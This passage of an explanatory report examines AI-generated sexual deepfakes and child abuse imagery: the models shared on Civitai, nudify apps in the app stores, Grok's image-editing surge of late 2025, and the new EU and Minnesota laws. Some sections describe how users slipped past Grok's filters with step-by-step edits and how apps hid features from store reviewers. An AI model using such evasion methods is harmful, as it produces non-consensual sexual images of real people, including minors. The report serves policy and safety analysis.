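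Hawkins and colleagues at the Oxford Internet Institute studied the sharing of models made to depict real people. They collected the records of every model tagged "Celebrity" on Civitai, a site for sharing image models, from its launch in November 2022 to December 2024. They found 34,439 models with 14.9 million downloads, an average of about 430 each. Not all the subjects were celebrities; one was an Instagram user with fewer than 10,000 followers.

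The researchers then examined 15,349 variants of two model families by hand. The second was Flux, which the German company Black Forest Labs released in August 2024.

| | Stable Diffusion | Flux |
|---|---|---|
| Variants examined | 10,991 | 4,358 |
| Variants made to depict a real person | 810 (7%) | 1,271 (29%) |
| Of these, on Hugging Face | 11 | 186 |
| Of these, on Civitai | 799 | 1,085 |

About 96% of the variants that depicted real people depicted women. The Flux variants on Civitai had almost as many downloads after five months as the Stable Diffusion variants had after two years. Flux produced more realistic pictures, and better open models make better fakes even if their developers don't intend this.

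The study is better evidence of what people could download than of what they made. The researchers generated no pictures, for ethical reasons, and one download can lead to thousands of images or none. They also had to infer sexual intent from labels. Uploaders had tagged 14.5% of the "Celebrity" models "sexy" and only 0.2% "nude", but Civitai banned sexual images of real people, so uploaders had a reason to avoid the "nude" tag. The count also omits models people trained at home or shared in private groups.

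### AI-made images of child abuse

In its latest count, the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity, found 6,310 AI-made CSAM images in the first half of 2026, compared with 4,512 in all of 2025, according to *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026). The IWF's own data page, *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery*, gives a slightly higher total for 2025.

| Period | AI-made still images | AI-made videos |
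|---|---|---|
| 2024 | about 7,000 | 13 |
| 2025 | 4,586 | 3,443 |
| January to June 2026 | 6,310 | not included |

The 2024 figure for still images is calculated from the Internet Watch Foundation's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026), which reports that the total for images and videos rose 14% in 2025 to 8,029. That implies about 7,000 still images in 2024. If so, still images fell by about a third in 2025 while videos multiplied. The rise in 2026 is then less sharp than the comparison with 2025 suggests, though the monthly rate was still nearly twice that of 2024. InternetUA's *Кількість створених ШІ зображень із насильством над дітьми* (2026) notes that the new figure covers only still images.

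AI-made pictures were 1% of the 449,298 abuse images the IWF recorded in 2025. The IWF put 23% of the AI-made images in the most severe legal category, compared with 15% of other images, but it also put a larger share of them in the least severe category (64% against 50%). The difference in severity was clearer for videos, with 65% of the AI-made ones in the most severe category, compared with 43% of other criminal videos. These figures depend on where analysts look, and they leave out pictures that people make at home and never share.

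Children also report fakes themselves. A British service lets under-18s ask for the removal of sexual images of themselves, and since 2025 they have been able to say they think an image is fake. The Internet Watch Foundation's *Hundreds of British under-18s reporting nude or sexual imagery of themselves* (2026) counts 420 such reports in the first half of 2026, compared with 397 in all of 2025. Some of the growth may come from children learning that the option exists.

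The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) does not publish a count by model, so nobody can say what share of AI-generated child sexual abuse material comes from Stable Diffusion or any other system. *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (IWF, 2026) describes how offenders train models further on photographs of real abuse and make LoRAs of particular children, and how single apps now do work that used to require several tools. IWF analysts have also found subscription sites that offer AI models of children, some clearly based on known victims. Training a model on abuse images requires either the weights or a host that allows it, so open-weight models almost certainly account for part of the total.

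Britain has introduced an offence of making, possessing or supplying an image generator designed for CSAM, so the police can act against people whom a developer can't reach. The IWF also wants the government to make companies test models before releasing them. Once an open-weight model is released, its developer can no longer fix a problem in every copy. The EU's AI Act, by contrast, exempts many open releases from some of its documentation duties.

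### Civitai and its payment companies

Once a model is public, the sites that host it can still refuse to distribute it. Hugging Face prohibited content published without the consent of the people in it, yet Hawkins and colleagues found almost 200 models of real people there. Civitai banned only suggestive pictures of real people, so a model could stay up if its sample pictures showed the person fully dressed. Civitai enforced its rules against child abuse more actively. It reported blocking 400 attempts to upload models meant for AI-made CSAM, and the researchers found no model designed to make realistic pictures of minors.

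Hawkins and colleagues suggested banning the most active uploaders. One user had posted 975 of the "Celebrity" models, but that was less than 3% of the total, and half of the 2,804 uploaders had posted only one model. Money was not much of a motive, since tips for all these models totaled about $1,500, or four cents per model.

Civitai itself did need money, and in May 2025 it lost its card processor, which considered sexual AI content too risky. Later that month the site banned models and images of real people, saying that potential new payment partners required this. Payment companies, which had already changed what Smashwords and Pornhub would carry, had within days led Civitai to adopt a rule it had gone two and a half years without.

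The ban removed the models from one site but did not destroy the files. 404 Media reported that users had uploaded more than 5,000 of the models to Hugging Face by July.

Hugging Face also has pages called Spaces, where visitors can run a model in a web browser. Even if the model's weights are open, requests go through an online service that could check them, much as OpenAI does. WIRED described a test by the non-profit research group AI Forensics, which set up image-editing pages that recorded requests and produced no pictures. In a week they received more than 1,000 prompts. Of these, 73% were sexual, and 83% of the sexual ones, or about 60% of all prompts, asked to undress or sexualise the person in the uploaded photograph. Of the sexual requests, 6.7% targeted apparent children. Pages like these may attract people whom other services have refused, so the 60% figure is probably higher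 than it would be for ordinary image editors. But at that level, most blocks would be correct even with a mediocre classifier.

### Undressing apps in the app stores

Most people will never train a model, but they can install an app. A developer who wants to sell fake nude images has good reason to run an open-weight model on his own server, because a hosted model's provider could refuse the requests or close his account. The share of these apps built on open-weight models is unknown, because customers can't see which model an app uses and some face-swapping apps may rely on older software.

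Developers usually need Apple's App Store or Google Play to reach phone users easily. Both companies review apps before listing them, and both prohibit nudify apps. In January 2026, *Broken Promises*, a report by the watchdog group Tech Transparency Project, identified 55 apps on Google Play and 47 in Apple's store that could undress women in photographs or put them in minimal clothing. Three months later, the group reported that both stores ran advertisements for such apps and suggested related search terms. Its *Dangerous by Design* counted 31 such apps listed as suitable for minors.

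In 2024 the office of San Francisco's city attorney, David Chiu, sued 16 undressing websites, which had drawn 200 million visits in half a year. On 16 July 2026 he sent letters to Apple and Google about 13 apps, eight in Apple's store and five in Google's. TechSpot's *San Francisco warns Apple and Google to stop profiting* (2026) reports his argument that the companies were aiding and abetting the sale of illegal deepfake pornography because they hosted the apps, processed the payments and kept a share. He gave them 28 days to respond and warned of penalties of at least $25,000 per violation. He also asked them to stop processing payments for the developers and to keep checking for replacement apps.

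Google removed all five apps. Apple removed three, began closing their developers' accounts, and told four other developers to fix violations or face removal.

The developers had advertised most of the 13 apps as face-swapping tools, which can put a friend's face on a film star as a joke or on a naked body. Researchers at Cornell and Georgetown universities tested 155 such apps from the two stores. Indicator's *Most faceswap apps in the Apple and Google stores* reports that 109 of them, or 70%, could make fake nudes and that 16 more blocked only some attempts. The other 30 apparently blocked every attempt. So a developer can offer face swaps without offering nudes, and a store could make that a condition of listing. Reviewers would have to test each app with a nude picture, because no developer in the study described its app as a nudify app.

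### What the $3.9 billion counts

The Tech Transparency Project published a third investigation, *How Apple and Google Make It Easy for Kids*, on 19 October 2026. The group set up four accounts for an imaginary 13-year-old boy, two with each company, and turned on parental controls for one of each pair. It searched for 14 terms and used AI-generated pictures of women to test the first 15 apps that each search returned. Across the four accounts, it classed 135 apps as nudify apps. The analytics firm AppMagic estimated that they had 5.5 billion downloads and $3.9 billion in global revenue.

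That sum is what the apps earned from all customers for all features, not Apple's and Google's income or the amount spent on fake nudes. The group's search terms included "AI photo editor" and "AI video generator" as well as "undress". EconoTimes' *Teen Test Accounts Reached 135 Sexualized Image Apps on Apple, Google Stores* (2026) notes that the count included apps that could only add a bikini or lingerie, that the group did not specify how many could produce full nudity, and that Apple disputed the label for some editing apps.

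Sherman (2026), in *Apple and Google Must Answer for 'Nudify' Apps*, wrote that Apple and Google had made a combined $3.9 billion from nudify apps "such as Grok". If the stores took their usual 15% to 30%, their share would be about $0.6 billion to $1.2 billion. Sherman, a campaigner for the women's rights group UltraViolet, was right to question whether Grok belongs in the stores, but Grok is a general chatbot. If it is one of the 135 apps counted in the $3.9 billion, that total also includes subscriptions people bought in the app for help with homework or programming.

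The 135 apps averaged about 41 million downloads and $29 million in revenue each, which suggests that popular general apps dominate the total. Estimates for narrower groups of apps are far smaller, including one for the whole nudify business in *AI Nudifiers continue to reach millions and make millions* (Mantzarlis, 2025).

| Estimate | What it covers | Revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Mantzarlis, July 2025 | The nudify business, per year | up to $36 million |
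| Tech Transparency Project, January 2026 | Apps in the two stores that could undress women | $117 million |
| Tech Transparency Project, April 2026 | Apps in a second search, over their lifetime | $122 million |
| Tech Transparency Project, October 2026 | 135 apps available to the 13-year-old's accounts | $3.9 billion |

The group's figure grew 32-fold between April and October. That increase must mostly reflect a wider definition, because the business can't have grown that fast. A more defensible estimate is that apps sold mainly for this purpose have earned more than $100 million.

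The test is better evidence about children's access. With parental controls on, the Apple account could reach 24 of the apps instead of 61. Google's controls made no visible difference, with 51 apps available when they were on and 47 when they were off. Both companies base age ratings on what developers report about their own apps, so a developer can get past the controls by lying.

### Apps that change after approval

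Apple changed its review rules three days after the group asked it for comment and before the group published its report. From 16 October 2026 the guidelines explicitly prohibit apps that generate non-consensual intimate imagery, and they tighten the ban on features that developers hide during review. Sherman objects that the old rules already prohibited such apps. The new wording makes removals easier to justify, but finding the hidden features is the harder task.

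On 2 November WIRED, using research by AI Forensics, reported how developers hid tools for making sexual images in their apps. One app on Google Play offered only new hairstyles and outfits to anyone, including a reviewer, who installed it from the store in the usual way. People who arrived through an advertisement on one of Meta's platforms could get a different screen, loaded from a website, with the hidden tools.

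AI Forensics traced the network through the settings of the websites that the apps loaded, and found 444 app records. *Nudify apps are hiding in plain sight* (Gangwar, 2026) describes these as apps and websites and reports that the researchers traced them to Chinese developers and a Hong Kong company. *日常AI工具暗藏性深偽功能 研究揭廣告與商店審核漏洞* (林, 2026) reports that only 27 of the 444 were available on Google Play and 21 in Apple's store on 11 September.

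Apple told WIRED that the apps complied with its rules when it reviewed them and that the developers changed the web content afterwards. It removed 19 of them after the magazine supplied the web addresses. Google had already removed most of the apps on its store before WIRED contacted it. The licensers of 1662 kept a copy of each manuscript so that nobody could alter the text after approval. An app that loads its screens from a website has no fixed text to keep, so the store has to keep checking it while it is on sale. A small non-profit found the network from outside the stores, so Apple, with far more money and staff, could do this too.

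Meta had information that the app reviewers lacked, because the advertisements led to the hidden tools. AI Forensics identified more than 84,000 advertisements from 2026 that matched the network's pattern. Meta said it had acted against 11,600 advertising accounts and other assets linked to the websites and had blocked 209 apps from advertising. In 2025, it sued the developer of another nudify app, Crush AI, after more than 8,000 of that app's advertisements appeared on Facebook and Instagram in two weeks. All three companies earn commissions or advertising revenue from these apps, which gives them a reason not to examine the apps too closely.

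On 18 November three Democratic senators wrote to Meta, Google and Apple about "nudify" apps, though the letters impose no penalty. *Wyden, Markey, Lujan Question Tech Companies Over Proliferation of 'Nudify' Apps* (Office of Senator Ron Wyden, 2026) quotes the senators' doubts about whether the app stores can identify repeat offenders and monitor apps after approval.

Removing an app from a store also does little about copies already on phones. By 28 September Apple had removed 25 of the apps the Tech Transparency Project identified, and Google had removed six, but the removed apps still worked on the group's test phones. Apps that depend on a developer's server stop working only when the developer or the company renting out the server shuts it down. A copy of Stable Diffusion on a home computer doesn't need a server.

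## Grok's image editor, December 2025–January 2026

Unlike Stable Diffusion, Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, is a hosted model, so xAI could have refused any request. xAI also owned X, formerly Twitter. People could use Grok privately through its app or website, or publicly on X by tagging its account in a reply to someone's post. The account then posted its answer, including any picture, in the same thread.

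*@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) describes the four steps it used to take to make and post a sexual fake of a real person: finding a capable tool, getting a photograph of the target, generating the picture in private, and posting it. On X the photograph was often already there, and a single reply was enough to generate the fake and publish it. The former boyfriend who wanted to send a fake to a woman's employer could have had Grok post one beneath her photograph.

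### From the first apology to the block

In August 2025 xAI introduced a "Spicy Mode" that let users make adult content on Grok's website. In December more and more people on X asked Grok's public account to undress people in posted photographs, often with prompts as simple as "put her in a bikini". AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026) records that on 28 December the account posted an apology for sexualised images of two girls aged between 12 and 16.

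Use of Grok's image generator took off at the end of December 2025, just after Musk announced that X users could edit any picture on the site with one click. On 31 December he posted a Grok picture of himself in a bikini and another of a SpaceX rocket with a woman's undressed body on it. In *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, a New York Times investigation, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) counted 311,762 images from the Grok account in the nine days before those posts. In the nine days from 31 December, the account posted more than 4.4 million, about 14 times as many.

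By 3 January, Grok's account had posted that it had found "lapses in safeguards" and was urgently fixing them (Fatimah, 2026, *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images*), but a chatbot's post is weak evidence of what xAI's staff were doing. Musk wrote on 3 January that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. His rule treated the user as the author and xAI as a host, although the user had typed a sentence and xAI's software had made and published the picture.

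On 9 January (8 January according to The New York Times), X limited image generation and editing through the Grok account to paying subscribers. Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026) pointed out that the separate Grok app still made pictures for free. On 14 January X announced that it had stopped the account from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing, even for subscribers. The German broadcaster DW reported that X was also blocking some image requests by location. TechSpot mentioned reports that the new editing block was easy to get around.

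By then governments had begun to cut off access. Indonesia restricted Grok on 10 January and Malaysia did so the next day (Ang 2026, *Malaysia and Indonesia move to ban Musk’s Grok AI*). The Philippines announced a ban on 15 January. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, explained that Malaysia acted after repeated misuse, despite earlier warnings and safeguards that depended largely on users reporting images afterwards. Strangers might already have seen an image before anyone could report it.

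All three governments promised to restore access once the companies complied with local law. Indonesia restored it on 1 February, according to The Jakarta Post's *Indonesia lets Grok resume, lifting ban over sexualised images* (2026). The suspension had lasted about three weeks and had also blocked Indonesians who used Grok for other purposes. Indonesian officials said they would test X's assurances and could suspend the service again. Business Today (2026) reported that Grok was available again in all three countries.

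Apple and Google could have pressured xAI through their app stores. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reported that both kept Grok available, although they had removed similar apps from other developers. In an open letter, 28 women's and advocacy groups had asked Apple and Google to act.

### How many images

The best-known estimate comes from *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026), by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British non-profit. Grok produced about 4.6 million images on X from 29 December to 8 January. Researchers drew a random sample of 20,000, and an AI tool classed 12,995 of them, or 65%, as photorealistic sexualised images of people. Scaling up from the sample, the center estimated a total of about 3 million, or 190 a minute. It also found 101 sexualised images in the sample that appeared to show children,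 which scales up to about 23,000.

Chance in the sampling could shift the 65% by less than one percentage point. The figure for children rests on only 101 pictures, so chance alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000. The sorting tool's errors matter more than chance for the larger number. The center reported an F1 score of 95%, and a tool with that score could have flagged somewhat too many images or too few, so the true total under the center's own definition could be anywhere from about 2.7 to 3.3 million.

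The definition was broad, covering sexual poses and sexual fluids but also anyone in underwear, swimwear or similarly revealing clothing, so an invented woman in a bikini on a beach would count. Because the center did not examine the prompts or the original photographs, it could not tell how many images showed real people, how many of those people had agreed, or how many of the originals were already sexualised.

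The estimate also counts images, and one victim can appear in many of them. At its peak, the MrDeepFakes site, which has since closed, held 43,000 videos of about 3,800 people, an average of about 11 each. Nobody has published a similar count of the people in Grok's images.

News reports have also blurred the figures. AFP's *Musk's Grok created three million sexualized images, research says* (2026) described the 3 million as images of women and children, but they include men. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) referred to at least 23,000 CSAM images, but 23,000 is a central estimate, not a minimum, and a sexualised picture of a child does not always meet the legal definition of CSAM. The center's staff took steps to avoid viewing images that might meet it. They checked by hand that the people in the flagged pictures were clearly under 18, which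 removed doubtful cases but could not recover any children the software had missed.

Conger and colleagues made a separate, more cautious estimate. They ran two AI models on 525,000 images, one to find images containing women and the other to judge whether those images were sexual, and checked a selection by hand. AI Forensics had already published a third analysis, based on images collected mostly before the surge. Bouchaud's *Grok Unleashed* describes how the group gathered 20,000 images from the account without filtering by subject.

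| | AI Forensics | Conger and colleagues | Center for Countering Digital Hate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | 25 December–1 January | 31 December–8 January | 29 December–8 January |
| Images analysed | 20,000 | 525,000 (from 1–7 January) | 20,000 |
| What counted | People in minimal attire | Sexualised images of women | Sexualised images of anyone |
| Share of images | 53% | at least 41% | 65% |
| Estimated total | none | 1.8 million | 3 million |

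The difference between 1.8 million and 3 million is smaller than it looks. Women made up 81% of the minimally dressed people in the AI Forensics sample. If that share also applied to the center's images, about 53% of all the pictures would be sexualised images of women, compared with the newspaper's 41%. The newspaper's deliberate caution and the center's wider definition could explain the remaining gap. The two extra days add little to the difference, because the totals leave at most about 220,000 images for 29 and 30 December. Daily output therefore rose about fourfold after Musk's posts of 31 December, though the feature was also spreading on its own at the time.

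Even by the lower estimate, Grok produced an average of 200,000 sexualised images of women a day. At that rate, it would have taken about five hours to make more images than MrDeepFakes had videos (43,000). Those videos were pornographic, while many of Grok's images showed women in swimwear, so this compares only volume, not the harm to each person.

### What the restrictions changed

The January restrictions reduced the output on X. Conger and colleagues found that limiting access to paying users significantly cut the number of images. AI Forensics found that the share of images showing people in minimal attire fell from around half at the turn of the year to below 10% by 13–14 January. If the total number of images only halved, there would be about 90% fewer such pictures.

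Most of the fall came before 14 January, when X announced its block on undressing people, so the block is unlikely to be the main cause. AI Forensics interpreted the fall as a sign that some safeguards were already working. The limit to subscribers may also have changed what people asked for, because verified users made 22% of the images before it and virtually all of them afterwards. Like arXiv's cap, the limit reduced volume without anyone judging the content. AI Forensics objected that X should have removed the capability instead of making it a paid feature.

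After the block, Grok largely ignored requests for bikinis on X but still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. The restrictions did not cover Grok's app or website. AI Forensics examined 2,000 conversations with Grok and found that the overwhelming majority contained nudity or sexual activity, some involving people who may have been minors. Desmarais (2026) reported on 21 January that people were still making explicit images with Grok. Some users may have moved from the public account to the private app. No outsider has counted the private images, so the effect on Grok's total output is unknown.

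Fontana and colleagues at Delft University of Technology provide the best later evidence. They sampled 2 million public Grok conversations on X from 19 February to 27 March 2026 and analysed the 50,041 in which Grok had made an image. An open-weight AI model flagged 2,643 of these as containing a sexual image of a real person, made at a user's request. A researcher reviewed every flagged conversation and confirmed 1,526, or 3.05% of those analysed. Excluding the 57 in which users presented themselves as the person pictured lowers the share to 2.94%.

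Pictures were missing from another 1,436 conversations, perhaps because X had removed them. Even if all the missing pictures had been sexual images of real people, the share would be under 6%. But the study counted only cases where the user had asked for a sexual image, while the January estimates were based on the finished pictures. The study also began after the restrictions, so Fontana and colleagues could not tell whether abuse had gone up or down.

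Their findings help explain how requests still got through. Users rarely needed to ask for nudity. They asked Grok to shorten a skirt, make a dress transparent, change a pose or add a second person in an embrace. Three-quarters of the confirmed conversations combined at least two kinds of change. A filter that looks for explicit words, or checks each edit separately, will miss many of these requests. The researchers recommend checking the whole conversation, including the original photograph, before the account posts anything.

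Closing accounts would also have helped. The 1,526 cases came from 839 users, and nine of those users made a fifth of the requests, about 34 each. X had restricted image generation to subscribers by then, so these were presumably paying customers it could identify.

In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that Grok's platform still hosted explicit AI-generated content. In September, the Canadian Centre for Child Protection found that the chatbot was still generating banned content, according to *X continues to host CSAM content* (Hutchinson, 2026).

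### One owner for the generator and the host

When different companies run the generator and the host, each has a chance to stop what the other lets through. If someone uses ChatGPT to make a fake image that OpenAI's classifiers miss and posts it on X, X can still remove the post. If X ignores the victim's complaint, OpenAI can still close that person's ChatGPT account. With Grok, the same owner decided whether to generate an image and whether to leave it up.

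That owner had a commercial reason to be lenient. On 6 January X's head of product, Nikita Bier, announced that traffic had surged over four days, bringing the highest engagement in the company's history, though he did not mention the images. X also did a poor job of removing the images it hosted. On 15 January, 29% of the sexualised images of children in the center's sample were still on the site. Even where X had removed the post, the picture often remained available at its own web address.

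Common ownership of X and xAI can't be the whole explanation. X was already slow to act on such complaints, according to a 2024 audit that Fontana and colleagues cite. In three weeks, X removed none of the test images that researchers reported as non-consensual nudity, but it quickly removed those they reported for copyright. OpenAI owned both Sora 2 and the app where people shared its videos, yet it still required real people to opt in. Common ownership removed the platform as a second check, but xAI could still have made its own safeguards strict.

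People did not need tricks to get the pictures in December. The fall in mid-January suggests that xAI could have cut the output on X within days, but it chose not to until the outcry. According to internal documents that Vergnolle cites, Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. X's three annual risk reports to the EU never assessed Grok, although the chatbot was part of the site.

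Outsiders had trouble checking for themselves. In late 2025 the Delft researchers asked X for data on Grok under the EU's Digital Services Act, and X refused. They collected their sample through ten accounts of their own, which probably broke X's rules. Regulators can demand more information than researchers can, but they work slowly. Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, opened an inquiry into X on 12 January, and its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) shows that it was still gathering evidence in October.

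## Laws that make AI developers answerable, 2025–2026

The regulators who pursued X in January 2026 over pictures Grok generated relied mostly on laws about what a website shows visitors. By that summer, the European Union and the state of Minnesota had each passed a law about what an AI tool can make.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, the AI Act, bans AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent. Most of the regulation postpones or simplifies older duties. Spain proposed the ban, and the Council of the EU's *MS comments on the second Presidency compromise text* (2026) collects governments' replies. Ireland supported a ban but asked for careful drafting, Slovenia warned against duplicating existing laws, and Finland opposed new prohibitions that could delay the rest of the package. The European Parliament's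 press release *AI Act* (2026) reports a final vote of 423 to 57, with 174 abstentions, but that vote was on the whole package and doesn't measure support for the ban alone.

### What the EU banned

Since 2 December 2026, Article 5 of the AI Act has prohibited AI systems that generate CSAM. The ban also covers systems that, without an identifiable person's explicit consent, generate or alter realistic images, video or audio showing that person's intimate parts or showing them in sexually explicit activity.

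Almost any image generator could produce such material if someone worked at it, so the article narrows the ban. A provider, meaning the company that puts a system on the EU market, breaks it in either of these situations:

1. The system's intended purpose is to make such material.
2. The system's design, training or features make such material a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" without significant technical modification, and the provider lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards to prevent it reliably and to correct misuse that people observe or report.

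A deployer breaks the ban only by using a system for the purpose of making the material. A business that uses a badly protected generator for its Christmas cards does not break it, even if the generator accidentally produces a nude. The AI Act's definition of a deployer also excludes people who use a system for personal, non-professional reasons, so someone who makes a fake nude of a former partner at home is subject to national criminal law instead.

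The ban covers less than the public argument over Grok did. It does not cover a picture of a real woman in a bikini if her intimate parts stay covered and she is not shown in explicit activity. It also does not cover cartoons, physically impossible bodies, or changes to an existing nude that neither expose more nor alter the sexual activity, such as a new background. Many of the pictures that caused the outcry in January showed women in swimwear, so the ban would not have stopped them. It would not stop the faked office-party kiss either, whatever the former boyfriend meant to do with it.

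### How good the safeguards must be

Recital 12 of the regulation lists measures that count as safeguards: data cleaning, refusal training, safe prompt design, controls on requests and outputs, classifiers and filters, usage restrictions, abuse detection, and a way to report problems. A recital is an introductory passage that courts use to interpret an EU law, but it creates no duties by itself. OpenAI already uses most of these safeguards for ChatGPT's image generator.

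A provider does not have to adopt the whole list, but its measures must be reasonable for the particular system. They are adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of such material. They must also account for foreseeable attempts to get around them. Providers that keep control of a system, for instance by running it on their own website, may need ways to follow up on misuse and report it.

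The obvious complaint is that a provider can't tell in advance whether it complies. Article 5 requires safeguards that "reliably prevent" the material, while the recital accepts safeguards that "sufficiently reduce" its likelihood, and neither gives a number. Suppose a request to undress someone succeeds once in 200 attempts. One attempt will almost certainly fail, but a user who makes 200 independent attempts has a 63% chance of at least one success:

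$$1 - \left(\frac{199}{200}\right)^{200} \approx 0.63$$

Regulators could disagree about whether that outcome is rare or reproducible. A company facing a heavy fine will probably protect itself by refusing lawful requests too, because the ban doesn't penalise refusing too much.

A fixed maximum failure rate would not solve the problem, however, because the result would depend on who wrote the test prompts. OpenAI's Images 2.0 would have met a 1% limit in April and, on different prompts, exceeded it in September. Official guidance on how to test would help more than a number in the statute. The word "demonstrably" should at least give providers a reason to run tests and keep the results.

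The state-of-the-art standard also rises over time, and the companies with the best safeguards set it. A company will therefore struggle to defend doing nothing where competitors have shown that a safeguard works. The standard could burden small developers, although the requirement that measures be reasonable for the specific system leaves them some room.

### Three systems under the ban

The ban clearly covers an app that advertises undressing women, because it applies to the app's purpose, and filters are no defence. The developer could continue only with the consent of the people shown. Under recital 12, such systems should have a reliable way to collect and prove that consent. Having the customer tick a box would hardly be enough, since the customer is usually not the person in the photograph.

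Developers market many of these apps as face-swapping tools, so a regulator may have to rely on the apps' missing safeguards rather than their stated purpose. In the Cornell and Georgetown tests, some face-swapping apps blocked every attempt to make a nude, so the developers of the others will struggle to argue that blocking is too much to expect.

A general model that runs on its provider's own computers, such as ChatGPT or Grok, is lawful if its safeguards are good enough. ChatGPT's image generator, which has several layers of checks, would probably pass, partly because OpenAI's practice helps define the state of the art. Grok as it worked in December 2025 would probably have failed where it produced explicit pictures of real people, because users needed only a short request and xAI later showed that it could reduce such output quickly.

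Open-weight models are the hardest case. The AI Act exempts much open-source software, but not from the prohibitions in Article 5. Those prohibitions apply to AI systems, and the Act treats a model as a component that becomes a system once someone adds an interface or other parts. A developer that publishes only the weights could therefore argue that it has not put a system on the market. Whoever builds an app on those weights has put one on the market and takes on the provider's duties.

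If the developer releases a complete program, the argument will be about what counts as a "significant technical modification". Deleting the filter from the original Stable Diffusion hardly seems significant, so such a filter may not count as an adequate safeguard. Training a LoRA changes more of the system, but online tutorials have made it routine.

Recital 12 makes one allowance for open releases. When people get around the safeguards, the provider must take corrective measures that are reasonable given its method of distribution, "such as open-source releases". The regulation does not require Stability AI to repair copies on people's home computers, which it can't do, but the company could still publish a corrected version and stop offering the faulty one. The allowance concerns what happens after a release, so it gives developers no obvious excuse for skipping earlier measures, such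 as removing explicit pictures from the training data.

### Fines and the duty to mark AI output

Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, puts the maximum fine for breaking the ban at €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, it is whichever is lower. With turnover *T*, the limits are

$$F_{\text{large}} = \max(€35\text{m},\ 0.07T), \qquad F_{\text{small}} = \min(€35\text{m},\ 0.07T)$$

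A company with a turnover of €10 billion could face a fine of €700 million, and a small app developer with a turnover of €2 million could face one of €140,000. Most dedicated nudify apps probably come from small developers, for whom an order to withdraw the app would be a more serious threat than the fine.

The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises AI systems whose developer also made the underlying model, and those built into the largest online platforms. Grok on X meets both descriptions. The Office can inspect premises, order access to a system, make a company's promises binding and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover. A national authority will usually supervise an independent developer who builds a nudify app on someone else's model. National authorities will have the harder job of finding developers who hide behind changing app names and foreign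 companies.

A separate duty, in Article 50, requires providers of systems that generate audio, images, video or text to mark the output in a form that software can read. Systems on the market before 2 August 2026 had until the same date, 2 December, to comply. Tools that assist with standard editing are exempt, as are those that don't substantially alter what the user supplied. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of turnover, with the same lower cap for small companies.

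Marks must be robust and reliable only as far as is technically feasible. The duty gives a company such as Meta less room to release pictures with no readable mark, but it falls on the generator's provider and does not require social networks to preserve marks or show them to users. Many marks failed at those points in Indicator's tests.

### Minnesota's ban on nudification tools

The Minnesota Legislature's *Chapter 72--H.F.No. 1606* is stricter. It prohibits anyone who owns or controls a website, app, program or other service from letting users "nudify" an image or video, or doing it for them. To nudify means to generate or alter an image so that it shows an intimate part of an identifiable person that the original did not show, realistically enough that a reasonable person would think it was theirs. The law also bans advertising such a service.

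Each unlawful access, download or use can cost the owner up to $500,000. People shown in the images can sue for up to three times their actual losses, plus punitive damages. The law exempts only tools that require the user's "technical skill", which it defines as substantial artistic or technological judgment by a human creator. Painting a nude body by hand in Photoshop should qualify, and setting up Stable Diffusion at home and training a LoRA might. The law therefore mainly affects services that make the process easy.

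Legislators had heard from three women who knew and trusted the man who had turned their pictures into pornography. He had done the same to dozens of others. Only one of 198 legislators voted against the bill. Governor Tim Walz signed it on 7 May 2026, and it took effect on 1 August.

xAI sued on 27 July. MPR News (2026) quotes its complaint, which accepted that Minnesota probably had a compelling interest in stopping people from making and distributing nudes of others without consent. But xAI argued that the law also punished AI companies for helping to create a great deal of speech that the First Amendment protects. It included satirical pictures of President Donald Trump and of Musk in scant clothing as examples. TechSpot reports another of its points, that a business whose users made 100,000 such images could owe $50 billion.

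### The argument over breadth

An American court can strike down a law for overbreadth if too many of its applications, relative to its legitimate ones, would violate the First Amendment. Techdirt's *The Worst Person You Know Just Filed A Good First Amendment Lawsuit* (2026) argued that Minnesota's law had this defect. Mike Masnick, who wrote it, had no sympathy for Musk or for nudify apps. He thought a badly drafted law would let Musk pose as a defender of free speech and, if a court struck it down, would lead people to believe the courts had approved the apps.

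He compared it with Minnesota's earlier law against sharing private sexual images without consent, which the state's supreme court upheld in 2020. That law required intent and lack of consent, covered only private images and had exceptions for uses such as journalism. In a later article, Masnick wrote that the new law has none of these limits. Its definition of "intimate parts", taken from the state's criminal code, includes the inner thigh as well as the groin, buttocks and breast. Kathryn Tewson, a legal commentator he quotes, said that if she uploaded a picture of herself in a sundress and asked Grok to show her in a bikini, Grok would break the law.

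| | EU ban | Minnesota law |
|---|---|---|
| Bikini added to a real person's photograph | Outside the ban if intimate parts stay covered | Covered, on the state's own reading |
| Consent of the person shown | Makes the image lawful | Makes no difference |
| Good safeguards that sometimes fail | Can protect a general-purpose provider | No defence |
| Maximum penalty | €35 million or 7% of turnover | $500,000 for each use |
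| Position on 5 December 2026 | In force | On hold during an appeal |

In *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI's Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026), the Minnesota Attorney General's Office defended the law mainly by arguing that it regulates a tool and not speech. It said Grok's image generator lets users create things but expresses nothing itself, so xAI has no First Amendment rights at stake. The office quoted a 2024 ruling that compared selling software for breaking digital locks to selling lock picks for a bookshop, which is a different activity from reading the books.

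The comparison has a weakness, because a lock pick gives the buyer access to a book that somebody else wrote, whereas Grok draws the picture. But a court could accept that generating images is expressive and still uphold a narrower ban on images that undress real people.

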